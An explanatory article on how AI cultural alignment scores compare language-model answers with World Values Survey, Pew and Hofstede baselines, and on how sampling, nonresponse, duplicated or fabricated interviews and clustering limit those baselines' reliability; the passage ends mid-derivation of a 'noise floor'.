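# How reliable are the cross-national surveys used to score AI cultural alignment?

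## What are AI cultural alignment scores compared with?

A cultural alignment score measures how closely the answers of an AI language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) match the answers that people in a particular country gave to a survey. Researchers use these scores to judge whose values a model reflects, for instance whether its answers about religion or women at work are more like those of Americans or Jordanians. The practice spread from about 2023 and now has its own benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions and scoring rules that anyone can use to test a new model.

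Researchers score a model's cultural alignment by comparing its answers with a baseline, the results of a human survey. Most baselines come from one of three sources. The World Values Survey (WVS) is an academic project that has interviewed people about their values in waves since 1981. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American organisation, runs international opinion polls. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, scored countries on a few dimensions of national culture, such as individualism. All of these figures are estimates based on answers from a small part of each population, and different respondents, interviewers or survey years would have produced somewhat different results. Papers that score models often call the survey results the ground truth, but how far the scores can be trusted depends partly on how good the surveys are.

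### From answer shares to a score

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability a model gives each survey answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. One question offers a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy. In the survey, 41.2% of Americans chose the economy, as did 48.67% of people in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia. The model, one of Anthropic's, gave that answer a probability of 1.35%. The gap is about 40 percentage points for the United States, 47 for Turkey and 82 for Russia, so on this question the model is closest to the Americans, though still far from them.

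Researchers obtain the model's answers in several ways. Durmus and colleagues read the probability that the model assigned to each option. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) put each question to six models repeatedly and counted the answers. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) had the models state a percentage for every option ten times and took the average. Some prompts name a country, which can change the answers a great deal. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether sex between unmarried adults is acceptable, their model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, it gave that option 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians had chosen it.

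Most questions have more than two options, and researchers then need a formula that turns several gaps into one number. Call the country's shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the model's q₁, q₂ and so on. The simplest choice is the total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It runs from 0 for identical answers to 1 for answers with no overlap, and it has a plain meaning: the fraction of answers that would have to move to another option before the two sets matched. The Jensen–Shannon divergence instead compares each set of shares with the midpoint between them, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2:

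JSD = ½ × Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ × Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. Many benchmarks use its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance. Some papers use "JSD" for the divergence and others use it for the distance, so it is easy to misread a results table.

For a small example, take the WVS question on how important leisure time is in the respondent's life. The figures are made up.

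| Answer | Country | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Rather important | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Not very important | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Not at all important | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Model A differs from the country by 20 points on each of the first two answers, so its total variation distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the midpoints are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The country's sum is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.3), or about 0.044, and the model's is 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.4) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.3), or about 0.042. The last two answers add nothing to either sum because the model and the country have the same shares there. Half the total of the two sums is 0.043, and the square root of that is 0.207.

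Durmus and colleagues report 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which would give model A a score of 0.79. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the same answers would score 0.83. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) use a different scale in *SIMBENCH*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets. They divide the model's total variation distance by the distance that an equal split over all the options would get, and subtract the result from 1. An equal split is 0.25 away from the country in the table, so model A's answers, which score 0.79 on the first scale, would score 100 × (1 − 0.20/0.25) = 20 out of 100 on this one. (In practice Hu and colleagues divide by the average for a whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people themselves split evenly.) *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) explicitly warns that its distances are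 not comparable with those of other studies on the same benchmark, because the studies select questions and produce answers differently.

Model B gets the same result as model A on both formulas, although its error is arguably worse: it moves a fifth of the answers from "very important" to "not very important", two steps down the scale. Neither formula takes account of the order of the answers. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, does so by multiplying the share of answers that has to move by how far it has to move. If the whole scale has length 1, the distance is 0.067 for model A and 0.133 for model B. How much this matters in practice seems to vary. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, scored their method both ways and reached the same conclusions.

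### The main baselines

Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, probably the best known of these benchmarks, from 2,203 questions in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from wave 7 of the WVS, fielded in 2017–2022. A country's score is the unweighted average similarity between its answers and the model's, across all the questions that people there answered. Since Pew and the WVS do not ask every question in every country, two countries' scores can be based on quite different questions. By default, the model's answers were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

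The model tested in 2023 is now outdated, but researchers still use GlobalOpinionQA as a baseline. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues at Amazon tested their method on 28,763 of its country-question pairs, covering 131 countries. Zerhoudi used 60 of its questions across 12 countries in a November 2026 paper.

*WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) uses the answers of individual respondents. It turns the wave 7 interviews of 94,728 people from 64 countries and territories into more than 20 million examples. In each example, a model is given a description of a person and a question, and has to predict the person's answer. Zhao and colleagues tested four models on a much smaller probe set of 36 questions. They grouped respondents by continent, urban or rural residence, and education, and drew five answers per question from each of 46 groups. The best model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, came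 within a Wasserstein distance of 0.2 of the human answers on 75% of the questions.

The probe set is a weaker baseline than it looks from the headline numbers. The comparison for city dwellers uses 120 answers per question, and small groups count as much as large ones, so the result doesn't describe any actual population. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same 36 questions to check whether invented respondents have plausible values. Other recent work uses the wave 7 data directly. For example, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares four models with WVS answer shares on 101 questions.

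*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg et al., 2023) uses a different kind of baseline, the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map places countries on two dimensions, from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular values. Its data come from the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS), which merge the WVS with the European Values Study. A country's position depends on its respondents' answers to ten questions, on topics including happiness, trust in other people, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion are ever justifiable.

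Tao and colleagues standardised the answers of 393,536 respondents and ran a principal component analysis, a technique that finds the few combinations of questions which capture most of the variation between people. The first two combinations, which become the two axes, explain 39% of it. They rescaled every respondent's position by fixed constants, averaged within each country and survey year, and then averaged over the years from 2005 to 2022. Five GPT models answered the same ten questions, and the same calculation gave each model a point on the map. The score is the straight-line distance between a model's point (x, y) and a country's point (X, Y):

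d = √((x − X)² + (y − Y)²)

GPT-4o was 4.10 units from Jordan when the prompt didn't name a country, and 0.36 units away when the prompt asked it to answer as an average person born and living in Jordan. Naming the country cut the average distance across all 107 countries and territories from 2.42 to 1.57.

The map compresses the survey answers, so two populations can disagree on individual questions and still share a point if their differences offset each other. It remains popular, and *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the calculation nearly unchanged. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) rebuilt the map for 12 newer and smaller models, using only the 88 countries with complete data on all ten questions. They found that changing the tone of the prompt could move a model by up to 2.4 units.

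Hofstede's scores come with their own questionnaire, the Values Survey Module (VSM). The 2013 version has 24 questions with five-point answers, and a set of formulas turns a group's average answers into six indices: power distance (how far people accept that power is unequal), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Each formula contains a constant that the researcher may choose freely. Asseri and Asseri (2026) point out in *Calibrated to Whom?* that nobody has published the constants behind the country scores. The distance between a model's index and a country's published score therefore has no definite value. In an earlier test of GPT-4, Masoud and colleagues avoided this problem by checking only whether the model put countries in the right order on each dimension.

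Asseri and Asseri had a model called JEV answer as 12 Saudi and 12 matched American characters. They compared the gap between the two groups with the gap between the two countries' published scores, which cancels out the constants. The published scores come from different respondents, periods and versions of the questionnaire, and researchers have long disputed whether they describe nations at all.

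### What researchers conclude from the scores

Papers draw at least four kinds of conclusion from these numbers, and an error in the baseline does different damage to each.

The simplest claim is that a model is close to, or far from, one country. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with World Values Survey respondents from the three countries. The largest distance, 0.436, was between the Chinese model and the Chinese respondents. Errors in a country's survey data affect this kind of figure. If Chinese respondents held back on some questions, part of the 0.436 comes from survey error.

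Survey error seems to affect rankings of models less than it affects their scores, because every model is compared with the same survey data, but it can still change the order. Suppose that 50% of a population holds a view and the survey reports 45%. A model that answers 44% will then rank above one that answers 50%, the correct figure. Close scores are also common. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models, and GPT-4.1 scored 34.55 while DeepSeek-R1 scored 34.52, so a very small error in the human data could swap them. However, they found that the differences between most of the top models were statistically significant.

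The country that a model most resembles tends to make the headlines. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, followed by Andorra at 0.21. Naming the nearest country means picking the smallest of 107 uncertain distances, so a lead of 0.01 is weak evidence that Finland is the closest. The finding that GPT-4o is closer to this part of the map than to Jordan or Ghana is much more reliable. A model can also be far from even its nearest country. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed 106 models and about 95,000 WVS respondents in a common space of ten values. Most of the models were further from their closest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other, a distance of 0.484.

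Finally, a model may track the differences between countries whether or not it gets any one country right. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, JEV's answers in English covered 87% of the Saudi–American gap along the direction of Hofstede's scores. They also departed from that gap by 62% of its size, mostly because the model reversed the two countries' order on long-term orientation. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.546 to 0.591 between an index of the models' answers and Pew's results on how favourably countries view Russia. A model that overstated every country's favourability by the same amount would have the same rank correlation.

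Zerhoudi found that, for a typical answer option, the average of six models missed the share of a country's respondents who chose it by 19.9 percentage points and missed the difference between two countries' shares by 16.6. About 58% of the variation in the errors was common to all six models. About two thirds of that common part was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when one country was subtracted from another. Zerhoudi treats the common part as the models' mistake, which it may well be. But the calculation uses only the gap between model and survey, so the result would be the same if respondents in every country had given answers that were too flattering by the same amount.

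Models can also be compared with changes in a country's survey results over time. Daryani and colleagues followed 40 countries through up to four waves of the WVS. They found that recent models generally placed a country near its latest position on the cultural map, but captured only part of the distance it had moved and rarely reproduced a change of direction.

### Where survey error enters

Both Pew and the WVS aim for probability samples, which select people at random and give every member of the population a known, non-zero chance of selection. This allows a survey of a thousand people to represent many millions. Respondents still rarely match the population exactly, so survey organisations supply weights, which make some respondents count for more than others. If women are half of the population but 40% of the sample, each woman gets a weight of 1.25 (50/40) and each man one of 0.83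 (50/60). Tao and colleagues apply such weights, as does *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of models and Asian public opinion. It is less clear whether the shares in GlobalOpinionQA are weighted, since Durmus and colleagues define a share as one count of respondents divided by another, while Zerhoudi describes the shares as weighted.

Even a perfectly run probability sample has random error, because another draw would have picked other people. For a share p among n respondents, the typical size of this error is

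SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

which comes to 1.6 percentage points when 1,000 people split evenly. The formula assumes a simple random sample, which national surveys seldom are. To use it at all, Zerhoudi had to fall back on each country's overall sample size, because GlobalOpinionQA does not give the number of people who answered each question.

A larger sample reduces random error but not systematic error. A survey that never reaches people in a war zone will miss them whether it interviews 1,000 people or 10,000, and the larger sample will make the wrong answer look more precise.

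Survey researchers keep track of both sorts with a scheme known as total survey error, whose history Robert Groves and Lars Lyberg reviewed in 2010 in *Total Survey Error: Past, Present, and Future*. It follows a survey from the choice of respondents to the finished data file and notes what can go wrong at each stage:

- Coverage. The sampling frame, the list or procedure from which the survey staff draw people, leaves out part of the population, such as residents of remote regions or people without a fixed address.
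- Sampling. The survey reaches only some of the people in the frame. This is the random error in the formula above, and it grows when interviewers work through a few neighbourhoods where people resemble one another.
- Nonresponse. Some of the people selected are never at home or refuse, and others skip particular questions. Daryani and colleagues found missing answers in the WVS concentrated on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies, where a model's answers are of special interest.
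- Measurement. The recorded answer differs from what the respondent thinks, because of the wording, the translation, the interviewer's presence or fear of the consequences.
- Processing. Errors creep in between the interview and the published figure, through coding, editing and weighting.

Benchmark builders also process the survey data themselves. Some GlobalOpinionQA questions include "Don't know" as an answer option, but Zhao and colleagues treat it as missing and Wedgwood and colleagues drop it before computing the shares, so the same interviews can yield different baselines. Zhao and colleagues also removed every row with a duplicated interview number. They report 93,728 remaining respondents in the text, but the table in the same paper adds up to 93,278.

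Of the five sources of error, scoring papers most often quantify sampling error. Zerhoudi includes it in the margin around each comparison, and Daryani and colleagues redraw their respondents at random thousands of times to see how much a country's path across the map depends on who was sampled. It is more common to leave out uncertainty in the reference scores, as Asseri and Asseri note their intervals do. Coverage, nonresponse and measurement errors are harder to quantify, and a sampling margin can be narrow even when all three are large.

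## Who was interviewed, and are the interviews real?

Hofstede's original country scores came from employees of one company, IBM, whereas the World Values Survey (WVS) tries to represent all adults living in a country. Its target population for wave 7 was everyone aged 18 or over (16 or 17 where people can vote at that age) who had lived in a private household in the country for at least six months, regardless of nationality, citizenship or language. This definition excludes people in prisons, barracks and care homes, as household surveys usually do.

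Each national team had to plan for a minimum effective sample size, meaning the size of a simple random sample that would give equally precise results. The minimum was 1,200 in countries with more than two million people, 1,000 in smaller ones, and 1,500 in large and diverse countries such as China, the United States, Russia and Brazil. Only Argentina, Chile and Uruguay planned for less than their minimum. A scientific committee reviewed and approved the sampling plans in advance.

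Teams also had to translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. The target population includes people regardless of language, but teams did not have to provide a questionnaire that people who speak only a smaller language could understand. In a country with many small language groups, such people could be a sizeable share of the population.

Most teams sent interviewers to people's homes with a paper questionnaire or a tablet. Canada and the Netherlands used web questionnaires, Australia used web and postal questionnaires, and the United States used web questionnaires and telephone interviews. Hong Kong and Malaysia used both paper and web questionnaires, while Great Britain and Northern Ireland used home visits, web and postal questionnaires, and video interviews. The WVS's list of these exceptions omits New Zealand, where the team ran the whole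 survey by post.

The mode matters because people tend to answer sensitive questions more frankly when no interviewer is present. Six of the nine exceptions are English-speaking Western societies. Part of the gap between American and Jordanian answers about homosexuality, for example, could therefore come from how the two teams asked, and this would also affect a model's measured distance from each country.

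### What the national teams did

When the first wave 7 data came out, the World Values Survey Association's *3,...2,...1...We are LIVE!* (2020) announced that all the countries had used nationwide random probability samples. The association's short descriptions of individual countries' samples show that samples described this way varied a good deal.

New Zealand comes closest to textbook sampling. According to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zealand*, the team drew names from the electoral roll, which citizens and permanent residents must join by law. The roll leaves out people on temporary work or student visas, many of whom belong to the target population. The team planned to send each person up to four mailings between April and September 2019: a questionnaire, a reminder, a second questionnaire and a last reminder. It started with several times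 as many names as the 1,200 replies it wanted, but still thought it might fall short. It also expected too many replies from older people and too few from younger ones. Weights can correct the age balance, but the young people who didn't reply may think differently from those who did.

*World Values Survey Wave 7 in Serbia* reports that about two thirds of the interviewers were bachelor's students. The Serbian team defined its population as citizens over 18, which is narrower than the WVS rule and excludes foreign residents. It spread 1,210 interviews over 165 towns and municipalities, partly by random route, in which an interviewer starts at a given point and follows a fixed rule, such as calling at every fifth door. This method is useful where no good list of residents exists. But interviewers apply the rule unobserved, and they may be tempted to try the next door when nobody answers. People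 who are seldom at home are therefore the most likely to be missing.

Gallup Korea, which did the fieldwork in South Korea, left out Jeju Island because it has less than 1% of the population. Even if the islanders' answers differed from everyone else's by 50 percentage points, including them would move the national share by less than half a point.

Other details in *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea* are more worrying. Interviewers tried to talk to people at home, but could use a street or a café when necessary. This was fine if they had already selected the person from a household, but if they approached passers-by, the sample was no longer random. The published description leaves both possibilities open. Gallup Korea also aimed for 1,200 actual interviews, ten in each sampling area. Clustering interviews this way usually makes the effective sample smaller than 1,200. The company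 reported that every age group was within one percentage point of the census, but its sample percentages for the three groups add up to 103.

In Mexico, the team drew 496 electoral sections from an official list of 68,364 and interviewed 1,741 adults, between two and six in each section. *World Values Survey Wave 7 in México* notes that Mexican polls usually include 10 to 15 interviews per section, so this sample was unusually well spread. The team used the sections only to locate areas and then selected households within them, so adults who had not registered to vote could take part. It replaced 2.6% of the sections, about 13, because they were unsafe or hard to reach, so residents of the most violent or remote places are probably under-represented. The refusal rate was 58%, and interviewers could replace people who refused or whom they could not find, though they called again while still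 in the area.

Because the refusal rate is so high, the Mexican results depend on the assumption that people who refused would have answered much like people of the same sex, age and education who agreed. Nobody can check this assumption from the data, though the high rate doesn't prove that the results are wrong. The descriptions of the other three samples give no refusal or response rate.

### Pew's samples in GlobalOpinionQA

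Most questions in GlobalOpinionQA come from Pew, whose samples have not always covered whole countries. In its early surveys in China, for example, Pew interviewed people mainly in and around a few large cities.

The benchmark's data file, *llm global opinions*, lists some answers under "China (Non-national sample)", including those to a question on whether China will replace the United States as the world's leading superpower. The label is a useful warning, but it doesn't show who is missing.

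If researchers who use the file treat each of these labels as a country, China can appear twice in their results. If they delete the words in brackets, they mix partial samples with national ones. City residents are usually younger and better educated than rural residents, so a model compared with a mostly urban sample could look closer to China, or further from it, than it really is.

### A test of random selection

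Jabkowski, Cichocki and Kołczyńska argue in *Multi-Project Assessments of Sample Quality in Cross-National Surveys* (2023) against using response rates to compare the quality of samples, because survey organisations calculate the rates so differently. The European Quality of Life Survey, for instance, excludes people its interviewers never managed to contact from the calculation. For one Swedish survey, two official documents give different rates, 60.7% and 59.8%.

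They propose a check that needs no outside information. Take only the respondents who live in a two-person household with a partner of the opposite sex. Exactly half of the people in such households are women, so if the survey picked one person at random from each, about half of these respondents should be women too. The measure of bias is the distance from one half, divided by its standard error:

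bias = |p − 0.5| / √(0.25 / n)

Here p is the share of women among these respondents and n is the number of respondents. A bias above 1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose a survey includes 300 such respondents, 170 of them women. The share is 56.7%, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, and the bias is 2.3, which suggests that selection within households was not random.

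Jabkowski and colleagues gathered 1,125 national surveys from four European projects, conducted between 2002 and 2016, and applied the check to nearly all of them. About 25% showed significant bias, roughly five times the 5% or so that would fail by chance if every sample were random.

The worst failures were in Slovakia's part of the European Social Survey. In two early rounds, the Slovak team drew individuals from the national population register, and the bias was 0.56 and 0.94. The team then switched to having interviewers list the households in a street and select someone in each. The bias rose to between 10 and 12, and women made up 70–76% of the respondents in these two-person households, where the share should have been about half. Women are at home more often, and an interviewer under pressure to finish may settle for whoever opens the door. Hungary's results in the International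 Social Survey Programme also got worse after a switch from sampling from a register to sampling households. Postal surveys in France and the Netherlands did badly too, probably because the household decided who would fill in the questionnaire.

The WVS was not among the four projects, but the findings give some indication of which wave 7 samples deserve the most suspicion. Serbia's random-route design gives interviewers the kind of discretion that went wrong in Slovakia, whereas the New Zealand team wrote to named individuals. Before using a survey's results as a baseline, researchers can run the check, which requires only each respondent's sex, marital status and household size.

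A survey can also fail this check and still measure opinions well if the men and women in it think alike on the question. The check may not reveal that a survey missed poor or politically disaffected people. Researchers should run it on unweighted data, because weights usually correct the overall balance of men and women and can hide poor sample selection.

### Identical interviews

The errors described so far involve real interviews with the wrong mix of people. Some interviews in international surveys may also be fabricated or duplicated.

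Slomczynski, Powałko and Krauze (2017), in *Non-unique Records in International Survey Projects*, searched 1,721 national surveys from 1966 to 2013 for respondents whose answers to every question were identical to those of someone else in the same survey. They compared every pair of respondents within each survey, excluding age, sex and technical variables, and found 5,893 identical records in 162 surveys.

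To judge whether this could be chance, they adapted the birthday problem, the well-known puzzle about how many people must be in a room before two of them share a birthday. With N respondents and k independent yes/no questions on which people split evenly, the probability of at least one identical pair is approximately

P ≈ 1 − exp(−N² / 2^(k+1))

A survey with 30 such questions and 1,330 respondents, the average in the data, has a probability of about 0.0008, or one in 1,200, of containing identical records by chance. Identical records appeared in more than one survey in eleven, even though the average questionnaire had 228 questions.

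Answers to real survey questions rarely split evenly, so coincidental matches are more likely than the formula implies. Just over half of the affected surveys contained a single identical pair, and some of those pairs may be coincidences. But coincidence can't explain a 2000 survey in Ecuador, in which 733 of the 1,200 records were identical to one or two others. More than 80% of all the identical records came from 14 surveys.

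The WVS had the largest share of affected surveys of any project, 36 out of 184. Five of the 14 worst surveys belong to the WVS or the European Values Study (EVS), the two sources of the cultural map:

| Survey | Records | Identical to another record | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, WVS wave 5 | 1,500 | 539 | 35.9% |
| South Korea, WVS wave 5 | 1,200 | 354 | 29.5% |
| Mexico, WVS wave 3 | 2,364 | 537 | 22.7% |
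| United States, EVS wave 1 | 2,325 | 528 | 22.7% |
| Japan, WVS wave 1 | 1,204 | 195 | 16.2% |

The WVS data in this study stop in 2008, so they don't cover wave 7. The trend is somewhat encouraging, as identical records across all the projects fell from 0.84% of the total in 1981–1996 to 0.10% in 2006–2013. The older records still matter for alignment scores, because Tao and colleagues averaged each country's position on the cultural map from 2005 to 2022, which includes wave 5. Slomczynski and colleagues recommended that archives keep identical records and mark them, and the WVS responded favourably to keeping them. Unless researchers remove the copies themselves, Ethiopia's and South Korea's positions may still include them. Deleting rows with a repeated interview number, as Zhao and colleagues did for their benchmark, would not remove copied answers filed under a new number.

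The effect of the copies on the results depends on whose interviews were copied. Suppose nearly all the identical Ethiopian records came in pairs, with one real interview and one copy. If the people whose interviews were copied chose some answer 20 percentage points more often than everyone else, the copies would shift the national share by about 3 points. If those people were typical, the share would hardly move, but the survey would be less precise than its sample size suggests. Identical records don't prove fraud, since a clerk may have entered the same form twice.

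### The dispute over near-duplicates

Someone who copies interviews on purpose can avoid exact duplicates by changing a few answers, so Kuriakose and Robbins, in *Don't Get Duped* (2015), looked for near-duplicates. Their program, percentmatch, finds each respondent's closest match in the same survey and reports the percentage of questions that both answered the same way. They regarded a match above 85% as suspicious, and argued that a survey probably contained fabricated data if more than 5% of its respondents had such a match. Nearly one in five of the surveys they analysed exceeded that 5% threshold. The blog post *Can you trust international surveys* (2016) says they analysed 1,008 national surveys with over 1.2 million respondents, including Pew's Global Attitudes surveys.

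The 85% threshold came partly from simulations. Kuriakose and Robbins generated 100,000 artificial surveys, each with 1,000 respondents and 100 yes/no questions. No respondent matched another on more than 85% of the questions. They also examined two long-running American academic surveys and found 35 respondents above the threshold, fewer than 0.05%.

Four Pew researchers replied in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (Simmons, Mercer and colleagues, 2016). They mainly objected that the simulated people split evenly on every question, whereas real populations often agree. When they let the split vary at random from question to question, high matches became common. With 60 questions, 15% of the respondents in a typical simulated survey matched someone else on more than 85% of the answers, and with 20 questions, 91% did. Matches are also more common when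 questions have few answer options and when samples are larger, because each person is compared with more people.

Real surveys gave similar results. In four of Pew's American political polls, conducted by telephone with supervisors listening in, between 12% and 39% of respondents had a high match. In a large survey on religion, the figure was 39% among Mormons and 1% among Jews. People who share a worldview answer alike, so the test can wrongly flag their answers as fraudulent. This is a particular problem for cross-cultural research, because data from the most uniform societies would look the most suspicious.

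Pew had a stake in the argument, because its own surveys were among those under suspicion. Its evidence is strongest for short questionnaires, and everyone in the four political polls was asked only about 30 to 50 questions. Wave 7 of the WVS has about 290 items, which should leave less room for accidental near-duplicates. But Simmons and colleagues still found some when they drew 120 questions from a survey in Lebanon that had passed the 85% test. In an appendix, Pew also examined 367 of its international surveys. Sample size and the number of answer options predicted the rate of near-duplicates, as argued in the reply, but the number of questions was not a significant predictor.

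Robbins conceded in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016) that 85% was "not a magic number" and that a flagged survey need not be fraudulent. But the program had already helped the Arab Barometer, which he directs, find a small group of fabricated interviews, and had helped another project discover that it had published the wrong data file. Kuriakose and Robbins did not name the surveys they flagged, because their editors were worried about legal consequences. Someone who uses a survey as a baseline therefore can't look up whether it was flagged, but can run the program on it for free.

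### Two later tests

Neither side in 2016 had many interviews that were known to be bad. Cohen and Warner (2020), in *How to Get Better Survey Data More Efficiently*, had 933 from the AmericasBarometer, a survey run from Vanderbilt University. The survey's staff had cancelled these interviews, which made up 7% of the 13,253 in nine Latin American and Caribbean countries. Cohen and Warner tested how well 141 quality checks predicted which interviews the staff had cancelled.

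The near-duplicate score came ninth. Checks that did better included the share of questions answered, the length of the interview and the number of interviews in one sampling area. This supports Kuriakose and Robbins to the extent that the score carries real information, and it supports Pew's view that nobody should rely on the score alone. The staff also cancelled interviews for reasons other than fraud, such as an interviewer failing to read out the consent form, so the ranking measures how well a check detects poor work in general. Interviewing someone in a café, which Gallup Korea permitted, counted as a fault.

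In *How Worried Should We Be?*, Castorena, Cohen and colleagues (2023) studied invented interviews. During a survey of 1,500 people in Venezuela in 2016–17, they listened to recordings, tracked interviewers' locations and examined photographs taken by the interviewers' devices. One photograph showed an interviewer in bed. They identified 460 interviews as fraudulent and replaced them during the fieldwork, which let them match 420 of the fakes with genuine interviews of people of the same sex and age group in the same area.

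None of the matched fakes reached the 85% threshold. Percentmatch is designed to find copied records, but these interviewers had made up new ones. Most of them had conducted real interviews first, and half had done at least five, so they had a fair idea of what people in the area would say. A survey can therefore pass the near-duplicate test and still contain many invented interviews.

The checks that WVS teams described would catch only some invented interviews. The Serbian team went back to at least 10% of its respondents, and Gallup Korea telephoned 30%. If an interviewer invents three interviews and each has a 10% chance of being checked, the chance that all three go unchecked is 0.9³, or 73%. If each has a 30% chance of being checked, it falls to 34%. New Zealand ran its survey by post, so it had no interviewers who could invent responses.

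The fake interviews affected the results less than one might expect. Castorena and colleagues compared the complete survey with a version in which the 420 fakes, 28% of the sample, replaced the genuine interviews. Averages differed significantly on between none and 13% of 113 questions, depending on how strictly they corrected for multiple comparisons. Relationships between variables, such as the one between education and political tolerance, barely changed. This is only partly good news for alignment scores, because most of them compare answer shares or averages rather than relationships. The fake answers also varied less than real ones on 82% of the questions, so they can make a population look more uniform than it is.

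Such extensive cheating is rare. Castorena and colleagues put the average share of invented interviews in the 2016–17 AmericasBarometer at 2%, and Simmons and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it seldom exceeded 5%. On the questions where the invented Venezuelan interviews differed significantly from the real ones, the average gap was at most 0.31 standard deviations. If 5% of a sample differed from the rest by that much, the result of an evenly split yes/no question would move by about 0.8 percentage points. This estimate uses data from one country, so it is weak evidence about others, and it doesn't apply where a fieldwork company copies records in bulk or invents results to please a client.

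## How much would the results change if the survey were repeated?

If a survey team repeated its survey a week later, the results would differ a little even if every interview was genuine, because the team would reach different people. Researchers can calculate the size of this random error from the sample design. If another organisation repeated the survey with its own sampling plan, interviewers and questionnaire, the results could differ by much more.

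### How precise are 1,200 interviews?

If each respondent scores 1 for choosing a certain answer and 0 otherwise, and a share p of the population would choose it, the scores have a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independently selected people divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). For 1,200 people and an even split, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. About 95% of such surveys land within 1.96 standard errors, or 2.8 points, of the true figure.

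Clustering makes a sample less precise than this, because the tenth interview in a street adds less information than the first. Suppose that each neighbourhood, or cluster, contributes m interviews, and that the answers of two people in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of their answers is made up of m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large:

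mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

For the Lebanese sample in wave 7 of the World Values Survey (WVS), the fieldwork company drew 120 clusters of 100 to 150 households and interviewed one adult in each of ten households per cluster, according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Lebanon*. (One sentence in that document gives the number of clusters as 1,201, but that would have meant about 12,000 interviews instead of 1,200.) If ρ, the correlation between answers within a cluster, is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, and the 1,200 interviews are as precise as about 830 from a simple random sample. The standard error for an even split rises to 1.7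 percentage points. The difference between two such surveys has a standard error √2 times as large, so an exact repeat would usually come within 5 points of the first result.

The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and the right value depends on the question. Where people of the same religion live close together, for instance, neighbors' answers can be much more alike on religion than on leisure. The table shows how much the value changes the margins of error in Lebanon and in Mexico, where the 1,741 interviews averaged only about 3.5 per cluster. These are 95% margins for an even split.

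| ρ | Lebanon: effective sample | Lebanon: margin | Mexico: effective sample | Mexico: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,101 | ±3.0 points | 1,698 | ±2.4 points |
| 0.05 | 828 | ±3.4 points | 1,547 | ±2.5 points |
| 0.10 | 632 | ±3.9 points | 1,392 | ±2.6 points |
| 0.20 | 429 | ±4.7 points | 1,159 | ±2.9 points |

The World Values Survey (WVS) required an effective sample of at least 1,200 in countries of Lebanon's size. Lebanon conducted 1,200 interviews in clusters of ten, so it met this requirement only if neighbours' answers were no more alike than those of people chosen at random from across the country. The European Values Study (EVS) set the same minimum, and Gedeshi, Pachulia and colleagues report in *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset* that eight of 16 countries planned for a smaller effective sample.

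Weights also make a sample less precise, since a few people with large weights can move the result. The usual approximation for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each respondent's weight. The mild weights in the earlier example, 1.25 for women and 0.83 for men, reduce a sample of 1,000 to an effective size of 960. Stronger weights can reduce it much more. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) reports an average design effect of 1.8 to 2.0 from the weights in Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group of US respondents, which means that the weights roughly halve the effective sample size.

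### The noise floor

Because the baseline is a sample, even a model that knew exactly what a population thinks would be some distance from it. This distance is the noise floor. For the total variation distance, its expected size follows from the standard error. The error in each answer's share is roughly normal, and the average absolute size of a normal error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. Adding up these averages and halving the total gives

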